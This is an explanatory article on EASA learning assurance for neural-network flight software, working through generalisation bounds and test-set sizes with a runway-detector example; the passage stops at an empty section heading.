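# Learning assurance in aviation: how performance on unseen data is guaranteed for trained models

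## Why aviation needs a new kind of assurance for learned software

Learning assurance is the set of planned actions that the developer of an aviation system takes to show that a model trained on data will perform well enough on inputs it has never seen. The term comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU. EASA began working out the details in 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software based on neural networks.

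Learned software gets its behaviour from examples. A camera system, for instance, can learn to find a runway by training on thousands of labelled photographs. Aviation has had a demanding method for approving ordinary software for decades, and most of that method still applies to the camera system, including its hardware, the code around the model, and the analysis of what happens if the system fails. But the method has no good way to deal with the numbers inside the model, which determine where the system places the runway.

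### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

Aviation assurance relies mainly on four standards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fit together. ARP4754 (ED-79 in Europe) covers the development of the whole system, ARP4761 (ED-135) the safety assessment, DO-178 (ED-12) the software and DO-254 (ED-80) the hardware. The current edition of the software standard is DO-178C, or ED-12C.

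In the safety assessment, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or gave a wrong output. The result determines the function's assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for those with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, a developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

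Say a system must sound an alert within one second when the aircraft descends below an altitude the pilot has chosen. Engineers break this down into finer requirements: read the altimeter every 50 milliseconds, compare the reading with the stored limit, and switch on the tone if the reading is lower. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each. Testers, working from the requirements, try readings above, at and just below the limit. A reviewer can then trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement.

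Testers also measure structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests have run. At level C the tests must reach every statement, and at level B they must also reach every outcome of every decision. At level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Reviewers look mainly at the gaps rather than the percentage, because a line that no requirements-based test reaches usually means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code was never required.

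A test in this scheme also provides evidence about inputs that were not tested. If the limit is 500 feet and the alert sounds at 480, it will sound at 479 too, because both readings go through the same comparison in the code, and anyone can confirm that by reading it. The method also produces no estimate of how often the software will be wrong. The reasoning is that if the requirements are right and the code meets them, there should be no wrong outputs to count.

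### How a model learns to find a runway

Suppose a company wants to use a camera in the nose of a small aircraft to find the runway during the approach. The input is an image, stored as a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. The output is eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the runway's four corners in the image. Nobody knows how to write rules that find the corners in all light and weather conditions, so the company collects photographs from real approaches and pays people to mark the corners by hand, creating what are called labels.

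This is supervised learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of the second EASA–Daedalean project, defines it as a search for an approximation f̂ to a function f that engineers cannot easily program. The search uses pairs (x, f(x) + δ), where x is an input and δ is a small error in the recorded answer. In the runway example, δ is a two-pixel error by the annotator.

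The approximation here is a neural network, which is a very long formula made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear steps. Its adjustable numbers, the weights, often run to millions. They start out random, and so the first predicted corners land more or less anywhere. To improve them the developer needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the model is. A common choice is the squared distance between predicted and labelled corners, averaged over n images:

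L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_w(x_i) − y_i‖²

where w stands for all the weights together, f_w(x_i) for the prediction on image i, and y_i for its label.

Gradient descent then lowers the loss a little at a time. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each slope shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a short way downhill:

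w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w · x, with x = 2, a label of 10 and a starting weight of 3. The prediction is 6 and the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope is 2 · (6 − 10) · 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the weight moves from 3 to 3.8. This changes the prediction to 7.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. A real training run updates millions of weights at once in the same way, usually on a small random batch of images per step, for many thousands of steps.

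No person decides what a weight should be during this process, but people do decide how many layers the network has, how large η is, and when to stop training. Developers usually make these choices by training several candidates, say twenty, and seeing which does best. This is why they divide the photographs into three sets. Gradient descent adjusts the weights using the training data. The developer holds the validation data back from that adjustment and uses them to choose among the twenty candidates. The developer then measures the chosen model on the test data, which have played no part in training or selection.

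The third pile is needed because only the test images have had no influence on which model was chosen. The validation images were also new to the network, but the best of the twenty models on those images may have won partly because it happened to suit them, so its validation score will tend to overstate how well it performs on other images.

### Where the chain breaks

The ordinary approval process requires detailed requirements that nobody can write for the runway detector. "The predicted corners shall lie within so many pixels of the true ones" is a good high-level requirement, but the more detailed ones would have to specify which patterns of pixels make up a runway corner. A company that could specify those patterns would not need machine learning. The labelled images take the place of the detailed requirements, but they define the correct output only for the images in the set.

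Tracing from a model's weights back to its requirements also fails. A single weight among millions, with a value of 0.0137, corresponds to no requirement, and the only answer to a reviewer who asks why it isn't 0.0138 is that gradient descent stopped there. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting a standard for learned systems, describes the same gap. People design ordinary software for other people to read, whereas a machine produces the low-level design of a learned model, and no one can trace that design directly to a functional need.

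Structural coverage also fails, because a neural network can get a perfect score too easily. A network runs the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so every neuron (one unit of the formula, with its own weights) is computed on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case, such as one photograph of a runway, can therefore give 100% coverage. Coverage is still worth measuring because it can reveal stray lines in the code that executes the network, but it doesn't show what the weights will do with the next image.

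The most serious loss is probably the ability to infer from one test how the software will behave on similar inputs. With the altitude alert, a reviewer could read the code and see that it would treat 479 feet the same way as 480. A reviewer has no comparable way to check that the detector will handle two photographs of the same runway alike when one was taken ten minutes later with the sun lower. The detector may well handle both, but its success on the first is at best statistical evidence about the second, and somebody has to work out how strong that evidence is.

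Once training ends, the detector gives the same corners for the same image, apart from rounding effects on some hardware. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the images. EUROCAE, Europe's standards body for aviation equipment, says on the page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for a network with fixed weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues correctly say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that they differ from those of conventional software because their logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements that a person wrote.

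In a 2021 draft, which Aviation Today (2021) quoted at length, EASA proposed shifting assurance to the data, the learning and the verification of the learning. It said the main challenge was "providing guarantees that the training performed on sampled data sets can generalize" to operational data that the model has not seen.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, as "all those planned and systematic actions" that show "at an adequate level of confidence" that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. These actions also show, with the same confidence, that the resulting component therefore meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

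Apart from the word "learning", the first half of the definition could almost describe DO-178C, but the second half is new. Generalisation means performing about as well on unseen inputs as on the inputs used in development. Robustness means continuing to perform when an input is slightly disturbed or conditions are bad, such as when there is a smear on the lens. Ordinary software standards have no equivalent of "a specified level of performance" in this sense, because ordinary software is not supposed to have an error rate. A runway detector will have one even if its developers make no mistakes, so EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation.

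EASA and the standards committee call this component a machine learning constituent. It combines one or more models with the data processing they need (for the detector, cropping and rescaling the camera image), so that the models and processing go through assurance as a single unit.

To organise the work, EASA and Daedalean extended the traditional V-shaped development cycle into a W. In a V, the developer works down from requirements to code, then back up through tests to the requirements. The W goes down and up twice. The first pass produces a trained model and checks it, and the second converts the model into a form that can run on the aircraft and checks it again. Developers train and evaluate the model in the learning environment, the hardware and software they use for this work, typically a rack of graphics processors. The inference environment is the onboard computer that runs the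 model. The steps below follow the description by Cima and colleagues and include the data and environment that each involves.

| Step | Data | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | None yet | Neither |
| Data management | Creates the training, validation and test data | Neither |
| Learning process management | None yet | Sets up the learning environment |
| Model training | Training and validation data | Learning |
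| Learning process verification | Test data | Learning |
| Model implementation | No new measurement | From learning to inference |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test data, if the developer measures again | Inference |
| Independent data and learning verification | Audits all three sets | Neither |
| Requirements verification | Tests of the whole system | Inference |

For the runway detector, requirements management is much the same as for any other avionics under ARP4754. It specifies how accurate the detector must be and in what conditions, and the developer records those conditions as the operational design domain. Data management supplies photographs of those conditions. If the requirements include wet runways at dusk, someone has to collect pictures of them, label the pictures, and divide them among the three sets.

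Learning process management is the planning stage. Before training begins, the team chooses its error measure, the architectures it will try and the rule for choosing among them, and sets up the computers. The team then runs gradient descent on the training data, checks the results on the validation data, changes the architecture or learning rate, and trains again.

The loop produces a single trained model, which the developer measures on the test data during learning process verification. This establishes what performance can be guaranteed on unseen inputs. The developer also studies the model's failures, which feed into the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues explicitly correct the first EASA–Daedalean report, whose wording suggested that iteration took place in this step. All iteration belongs to the previous step and doesn't use the test data. They add that developers can measure several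 models on the test data, but that doing so without careful control invalidates the guarantee.

Everything up to this point concerns a model on a development machine. The aircraft's computer is usually smaller and of a different make, so in model implementation engineers convert the trained model into an inference model that will run there, often with coarser arithmetic. Verifying the inference model involves the familiar software questions of execution time and memory use. It also involves asking whether the accuracy survived. A developer can run the test images again on the flight hardware, or can carry over the result from the trained model, but the second route works only with a good understanding of what the conversion changed and of what the learning environment contributed. (That environment is itself a stack of unqualified tools, and EASA would prefer applicants to lean on it as little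 as possible.)

Independent data and learning verification is the last step on the data side. Someone checks that the team used each data set for its proper purpose throughout and that the sets match the requirements, including those for wet runways at dusk. The process then rejoins the traditional one, and the detector must satisfy the system requirements like any other aircraft equipment.

EASA's W-shaped process is a good outline of learning assurance, but it gives little detail on methods. The guidance sets objectives, and Werner and colleagues complain that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for achieving them. For example, an applicant who must provide generalisation bounds still has to find a theorem that supplies them.

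All of this assumes that the model stops learning before it flies. Online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights in operation, is outside the scope for both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA's early approvals are for models trained offline by supervised learning, and the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI and starts with the first. Online learning is excluded because every measurement in the table applies to one fixed set of weights, and a detector that updated itself after each landing would soon be an untested model.

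### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Learning assurance is not yet based on any binding rule. Its fullest statement is the second issue of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. Level 1 means AI that assists a human, and Level 2 means AI that works in a team with one; these levels are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. In the foreword, EASA offers "a first set of usable objectives" and warns that they are not "definitive or detailed guidance". Although the paper is not binding, EASA can bring its material into a particular certification project through a Certification Review Item, the document in which it settles a novel question with an applicant.

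EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment in June 2026, with a deadline of 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also now covers Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human may be remote or absent.

The binding rules will come from a separate rulemaking task. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task builds on Issue 2 of the concept paper, so that paper's objectives are a fair guide to what the rules will contain. The task's first product was a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the notice was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

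That notice is general. A second is meant to adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to publish it in 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it had not appeared as of 10 September 2026. Comments on the first notice had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

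Industry is meanwhile writing a standard that would define how developers can comply, a counterpart to DO-178C for learned components. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the American engineering standards body, has been working on it since 2019. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation from 1 August to mid-September of that year. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, and only up to assurance level C.

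Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the proposed rules did come out first. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft focuses too much on the development process and not enough on what is installed in the aircraft.

That objection fits the way the FAA works. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance prescribes no detailed certification rules. Applicants bring a concrete project, and the agency agrees with them, in an issue paper, on what evidence will suffice. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, a function from Collins Aerospace (Cofer's employer) that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network to replace an algorithm that needs far more computation. Collins chose the function because the risk was low, since it is level D and the pilot is free to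 ignore it. The company submitted the network's design and intended conditions of use, a description of the training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA approved the method of compliance but did not lower the assurance required of the network, even though it is only part of a larger system.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence. They include the statistical error expected in the model's predictions and a quantitative measure of confidence in its output. Although Europe starts from the process and the United States from the finished model, an applicant with a runway detector will face much the same question from either authority about how large the error will be on approaches nobody has photographed, and how sure the applicant is of that figure.

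## What a generalisation guarantee states

A generalisation guarantee links the number of mistakes counted when a model is run on photographs the developer already has to the model's rate of mistakes in service. Stating the guarantee requires three definitions.

### Two errors and the gap between them

An error metric, m, scores one output against the correct answer. For the detector, suppose m = 1 (a miss) when any predicted corner lies more than five pixels from its true position, and m = 0 otherwise.

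The observed error of a model f on a data set S is its average score over the n labelled images in S:

E_obs(f, S) = (1/n) · Σ m(f(x_i), y_i)

A detector that misses on 80 of 10,000 test images has an observed error of 0.8% on those images. The same detector may miss on only 0.1% of its training images, so an observed error means little unless the data set is specified.

The operational error is the average score over everything the detector could meet in service:

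E_op(f) = E_(x,y)∼D [ m(f(x), y) ]

Here D is the operating distribution, which weights each kind of image by how often the camera will capture it, so clear afternoons count for much more than snow at dusk. Nobody can calculate the operational error, because that would require all the images, but it has a definite value for a given detector and D.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two:

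G(f, S) = E_op(f) − E_obs(f, S)

EASA's concept paper defines the gap in nearly the same way but uses its absolute value. For safety, the gap matters only when a detector does worse in service than in testing.

### The guarantee in full

A generalisation bound, the usual form of the guarantee, reads:

P_S∼Dⁿ [ E_op(f) ≤ E_obs(f, S) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

S∼Dⁿ means that S consists of n independent draws from D. The tolerance ε is the largest gap the guarantee allows, and δ is the largest allowed chance of drawing data so atypical that the inequality fails. For 10,000 test images and δ = 1%, a standard formula for test data gives an ε of about 1.5 percentage points. The detector that missed on 0.8% of its test images therefore has, with 99% confidence, an operational error of at most 2.3%.

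The 99%, which people often misread, describes how often the guarantee holds across different test sets. If a thousand companies each collected their own 10,000 images from the same operating distribution and tested the same detector on them, their observed errors would differ a little (0.7%, 0.9%, 0.8%), but the operational error would be the same for all of them. For about 990 or more of the companies, the operational error would be no higher than their observed error plus 1.5 percentage points. The remaining few would have happened to collect too many easy images, and would have no way of knowing it.

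1 − δ is the confidence that the bound on the model's error holds, not the chance that the next output is right. For example, a useless detector that misses half of all runways will show an observed error of about 50% on 10,000 test images, and the company can validly state with 99% confidence that its operational error is at most 51.5%. The share of inputs that a model handles correctly is 1 − E_op, which does not depend on δ.

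The risk δ applies to the company's single draw of test images, not to each flight. If that draw was unlucky, the figure of 2.3% may be wrong for every aircraft that carries the detector.

Learning theorists also use a shorter form, which Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* writes as P_S(e_D(h_S) > ε) < δ, where h_S is the model trained on the sample S. Here ε limits the error rather than the gap, and the two are the same only when the model makes no mistakes on S. A model that meets this guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), with δ covering the "probably" and ε the "approximately". Condurache at one point mistakenly calls δ the probability that the sample is a proper one. In the formula, δ limits the probability of a sample bad enough to mislead.

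EASA's concept paper calls the two errors "in-sample" and "out-of-sample", but it uses "in-sample" in two senses. It first describes in-sample errors as those computed during development, which would include training, validation and test errors. A few lines later, under the formula for the gap, the in-sample error is the training error. An applicant could therefore calculate the margin of 1.5 points for the test error but add it to the training error of 0.1%. The applicant would then promise an error of at most 1.6% instead of 2.3%, and that promise would be false for a detector with a true error of 2%.

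### Memorising the data

A program could store every training photograph with its label, return the stored label when given one of those photographs again, and return the same fixed guess for anything else. Its error on the training data would be zero, but its operational error would be close to 100%, because the camera will never take exactly the same photograph twice. Running the program on the test images would quickly reveal this gap, which can't be detected from the training error alone. Any valid bound that starts from training error has to allow for models like this one, which is why such bounds are hard to make useful.

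Memorising the training data is a fault only when there are possible inputs outside it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a case where there are none. Its experiments used simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that looks up its advice in very large tables. The vertical version has nine subsystems, each with 4,053,465 possible inputs. The developers trained small neural networks on every entry, tested them on every entry, and stored each wrong answer in a correction table. The vertical networks alone reproduced 97.77% of the entries on average. With the correction table, the system reproduced all of them and used about 223 MiB of memory rather than at least 4 GiB.

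This guarantee involves no sampling, so it needs no δ, and the gap is zero by construction. It is stronger than any statistical bound, but it covers only the entries in the table. A real aircraft's state almost always falls between two entries, and the system rounds it to the nearest one. The paper leaves a guarantee over the continuous range to future work. The approach cannot work for the runway detector, because an image of a million pixels with 256 brightness levels each can take 256^1,000,000 values.

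### Averages and worst cases

Suppose the detector fails on every approach with the sun low behind the runway and succeeds on all others. If 0.5% of images come from such approaches, its operational error is 0.5%. The guarantee holds, but the error rate is close to 100% for a pilot who flies into a west-facing runway every evening.

In this example the test set would contain about 50 of the bad images. An engineer who sorted the misses by sun angle would easily see the pattern, but the guarantee doesn't require anyone to do so. A developer can seek a separate guarantee for low sun, but the formula that gave a margin of 1.5 points for 10,000 images gives about 21 points for 50. The overall guarantee is also of little use for much rarer conditions. If a condition accounts for one image in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no example of it.

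A neural network can also give a good answer for one image and a badly wrong one for an image altered by amounts no person would notice. Even if every photograph in the test set had an altered version like this, the observed error would still be 0.8%, because the test set doesn't include the altered versions. The operational error could be just as low. If the camera produces one of these altered images once in a billion frames, they add at most a billionth to the average error, even if the detector fails on every one.

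Ruling them out takes a worst-case guarantee, which has no averages or probabilities in it. For a given image x, it says:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A worst-case guarantee states that no change to the image smaller than r can move the predicted corners by more than τ. Neither this guarantee nor a generalisation guarantee implies the other. For example, a detector that predicts the same corners for every image meets the worst-case condition but is nearly always wrong.

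EASA has separate objectives for this. Under LM-12, the applicant verifies that the trained model stays stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain. LM-13 covers adverse conditions, including snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause a failure. EASA considers formal methods, which mathematically prove statements like the one above, promising for LM-13. However, it says they currently seem limited to local evaluations, which cover the neighbourhood of one image at a time.

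Condurache argues that most safety concerns about machine learning, including brittleness, reduce to generalisation. This seems right for brittleness in ordinary service, because ordinary sensor noise is part of D and its effects are already included in the average. The argument is weaker for inputs so rare that they barely affect the average, because a model can fail on all of them and still have a very good generalisation bound.

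### An unlucky test set

A detector that misses on 1% of images has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent test images without a miss. A company that got this result would have done nothing wrong, but it would report an observed error of zero and might well believe the detector was better than it is.

Within the guarantee, the only protection against a misleading test set is to choose a smaller δ and accept a larger ε. With 10,000 images, reducing the chance of being misled from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raises the margin from 1.5 percentage points to about 2.1, a fairly small increase for a hundredfold reduction in risk. Repeating the test until the result looks good increases the risk. If a company draws ten test sets, each with a 1% chance of misleading, and reports only the most favourable result, its chance of reporting a false bound can approach 10%.

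### The four premises

Everything so far has assumed that the inequality is true in the first place. That depends on four premises:

1. The data are independent draws from the operating distribution.
2. The developer fixed the model, or the class it comes from, without sight of the data used for the bound.
3. The error metric has a fixed upper limit, and the labels are right.
4. The function that the developer measured is the function that flies.

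None of them appears as a quantity in the formula. If one fails, the calculation still returns 1.5 points.

Under objective DM-07, on verifying the data, EASA asks for evidence that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled". The wording is awkward, because uniform sampling and sampling from the right distribution usually give different data sets. If a team photographs as many snowy approaches as clear ones, its guarantee applies to conditions in which half of all approaches are snowy. EASA also requires the test data to share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is a weaker requirement than statistical independence, because two consecutive frames from one video are different data points, but a detector that handles one will almost certainly handle the other.

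The premise about prior use of the data depends on whether the bound comes from test data or training data. A bound from test data requires a finished model chosen without using those data. The concept paper warns that improving the model after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set and force the applicant to build a new one. A bound from training data can't rely on the same premise, because gradient descent chose the weights to fit the training images. The developer fixed only the model class beforehand, such as one architecture with every possible setting of its weights, so the bound has to hold for every model in the class at once.

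An upper limit on the metric matters in practice, and the squared pixel distance used in training has none. If one image in 100,000 throws a corner off by 10,000 pixels, that image alone adds 1,000 to the average squared error, yet a test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such image. Counting hits and misses avoids the problem because no single image can score more than 1. The observed error also depends on the labels, since it measures agreement with the annotators. If they all mark the painted threshold when they should mark the edge of the pavement, the detector will learn to do the same and the test will count the result as correct. For this reason, EASA singles out label checking for special attention.

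The last premise concerns the conversion from the trained model to the inference model. The applicant must verify that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties (IMP-06), assess the differences between the two platforms (IMP-07), and measure the inference model's performance on the test data (IMP-08). EASA waives IMP-07 if the applicant verifies all of the model's properties on the target platform. This is sensible because the function measured is then the same as the one used in flight.

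### What EASA asks applicants to show

Three objectives in the concept paper deal directly with the guarantee. The proposed third issue renumbers them, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* maps each one to its new number.

| Issue 2 | What the applicant must do | Proposed Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | S-LM-06 (a priori part) and SU-LM-14 (a posteriori part) |
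| LM-09 | Measure the trained model on the test data and document the result | SU-LM-10 |
| LM-14 | Verify the anticipated bounds using the test data | SU-LM-14 |

Under LM-04, the applicant is supposed to use statistical learning theory at the planning stage, before training, to say how large the gap could be. The concept paper quotes a classical formula based on the complexity of the model class, but adds that for large models such as neural networks the resulting bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. As an alternative, EASA accepts bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

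LM-09 is the direct measurement, and its result is used in the safety assessment. The applicant must also explain any difference between the LM-09 metric and the one used for the LM-04 bound, for example if one counts misses and the other averages squared distances.

Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the predicted bound against the measured error. This works well for a bound derived from theory and training data, because a test error far above the bound would show that something had gone wrong. It works badly in the two situations an applicant is most likely to face. In the first, the bound is so loose that it allows an error of 100%, so any test result passes. In the second, the applicant has taken the alternative route of deriving the bound from the test data, and would be verifying it with the same data. The proposed third issue seems to resolve this, since SU-LM-14 combines the a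 posteriori part of LM-04 with the old LM-14. But the third issue keeps a separate a priori objective, and according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the bounds from learning theory are still too loose to satisfy it for large networks.

EASA restricts models trained by unsupervised learning to level D and its equivalents outside the aircraft. One reason it gives is that the training data have no labels, which makes objectives LM-04 and LM-14 harder to meet.

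A generalisation bound, such as 2.3%, limits how often a model fails on new inputs on average, but it cannot show that the model will never fail on them. Industry readers sometimes expect more than this from LM-04. Bezzecchi and colleagues, for example, say that applicants will typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis "to show the model will not fail under new inputs".

It is less clear how much of this will become law through NPA 2025-07. The Czech CAA's announcement of the notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material alongside the detailed specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-independent, so details specific to machine learning, such as an ε and a δ, would probably appear in the means of compliance or the guidance. The part of the AI Act behind the notice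 (Chapter III, Section 2) requires representative data and an appropriate level of accuracy, but not a bound on the error on unseen data. Any such requirement in European law will have to come from EASA, and EASA's public summary of the notice does not mention one.

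## Guarantees drawn from test data

A developer who finishes the runway detector before opening the test set can treat each test image as one toss of a biased coin. The coin lands on "miss" with an unknown probability p, which is the detector's operational error. Because the detector is fixed, the randomness comes only from which images are drawn.

If the n images are independent draws from the operating distribution, the number of misses K follows the binomial distribution:

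P(K ≤ k) = Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) relies on the same fact, that the error count of a fixed predictor is binomial. The word "fixed" matters a great deal here. For a program that had memorised the test images, the formulas below would put the error under 0.03%, whatever its p is.

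### Three ways to compute the limit

Suppose the detector misses on 20 of 10,000 test images, an observed error of 0.2%. Could its operational error be 0.25%? A detector with that rate would miss on 25 images on average, and it would have nearly a one in five chance of missing on 20 or fewer, so the test doesn't rule it out. At a rate of 0.29% the chance of so few misses has fallen to 5%, and for higher rates it is smaller still. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.29%. In general:

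U(k) = the largest p for which P(K ≤ k) ≥ δ

The true p exceeds the limit U(K) only if K is so small that, under p, the probability of a count of K or lower is below δ. Such values of K have a combined probability of at most δ, so the limit holds with a confidence of at least 1 − δ.

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this limit in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. In machine learning it is also called binomial tail inversion. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) credits a 2005 tutorial by John Langford with making it the common framework for bounds from test data, because several older, looser bounds can be derived from it by approximation.

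The best known of the looser bounds is Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers errors that are not simply yes or no. It requires only that each image's error lie between 0 and 1. Write p̂ for the observed error. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and the independence of the images give

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · (E[e^(s(p − m))])^n

where m is the error on a single image. Hoeffding showed that the expectation is at most e^(s²/8) for any m between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²). *COIN* (2025), which applies the bound to question answering by AI models, then sets this equal to δ and solves for the margin:

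ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.22 percentage points, so the upper limit for the detector with 20 misses is 1.42%, almost five times the exact limit. Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the observed error, so it has to be wide enough for a detector that misses half the time, which is when the number of misses varies most between test sets. The number varies much less for a detector that rarely misses.

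Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of that steadiness. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), by Kenji Kawaguchi, Leslie Kaelbling and Yoshua Bengio, gives a version for held-out data. For a single fixed model it reads:

p ≤ p̂ + 2C · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2γ² · ln(1/δ) / n)

C is the furthest any error can be from the average, and γ² is an upper limit on the variance of the errors. The developer must know this limit in advance. For yes/no errors the variance is p(1 − p), so the developer can substitute this for γ² and solve for p. With 20 misses, this gives 0.37%.

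*Generalization in Deep Learning* calculates the margin for 10,000 examples, 90% confidence and a very large pool of candidate models. The margin is 6.94 points if the variance bound γ² is 1, and only 0.49 points if γ² = 0.05². But the calculation is for yes/no errors, whose variance is below 0.0025 only if the error probability p is already below about 0.25% or above about 99.75%. The 0.49-point margin therefore relies on an assumption that restricts p more tightly than the margin does.

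The table gives the upper limits for 10,000 test images at 95% confidence.

| Bound | Errors it covers | 0 misses | 20 misses | 80 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Any with fixed lower and upper limits | 1.22% | 1.42% | 2.02% |
| Bernstein | The same, with a limit on the variance | 0.10% | 0.37% | 1.07% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Yes/no only | 0.03% | 0.29% | 0.96% |

The exact limit is tighter than Hoeffding's by a ratio that depends on the sample. With no misses in 10,000, the ratio is about 40, although *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) puts it at about two when errors are rare. The confidence of the exact limit is usually a little higher than 1 − δ, not exactly 1 − δ as the paper states, because misses come in whole numbers and so the limit can take only certain values.

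For a yes/no metric there is little reason to use anything but the exact limit, which any statistics package can compute. For the detector in the previous section, which had 80 misses in 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gave an operational error of at most 2.3% at 99% confidence. The exact limit from the same test is about 1.03%.

### How many images a target takes

With no misses at all, the exact limit has a simple form, which *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives. The chance of n hits in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to δ gives:

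U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very nearly 3. A developer who sees no misses in n test images can therefore claim an error rate of at most about 3/n, and needs about 3/p images to show a target rate of p.

| Target error rate | Exact, no misses | Exact, one miss | Exact, five misses | Hoeffding, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 | 15,000 |
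| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,700 | 10,500 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1.05 million | 15 billion |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10.5 million | 1.5 trillion |

Showing that a model meets a modest accuracy target can take few test cases. EASA's *MLEAP* final report (2024), which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for the agency, describes a system that inspects parked aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95% accuracy. As few as 59 independent test cases could support a claim that the system meets this target, if it got all of them right.

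These are the smallest samples that can work, and a company that plans for the minimum will often fail even with a good detector. Suppose the target is 1 miss in 1,000 images and the detector's true rate is 1 in 2,000. The detector has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 2,995 images with no misses allowed. With 10,500 images and five misses allowed, its chance rises to 57%. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the smaller test 74% of the time. The company has to set the number of images before testing, because adding images until the limit meets the target invalidates the guarantee.

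Labelling 3 million images would take 50,000 hours, or close to 30 years of one person's work, if an annotator needs one minute to mark four corners in each image. The images must also be independent, which consecutive frames of one video are not, so the harder part is flying enough separate approaches to collect them. Some aircraft functions have to meet targets, stated per flight hour, that are much stricter than the one in the bottom row of the table.

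Test data is much easier to obtain for surrogate models, which imitate an existing algorithm or simulation. EASA wants test data to come ideally from the real world, with synthetic data where appropriate, but it allows a surrogate model's test set to consist entirely of outputs from a high-fidelity model. A computer then produces the labels, and generating 3 million of them may take a few days.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

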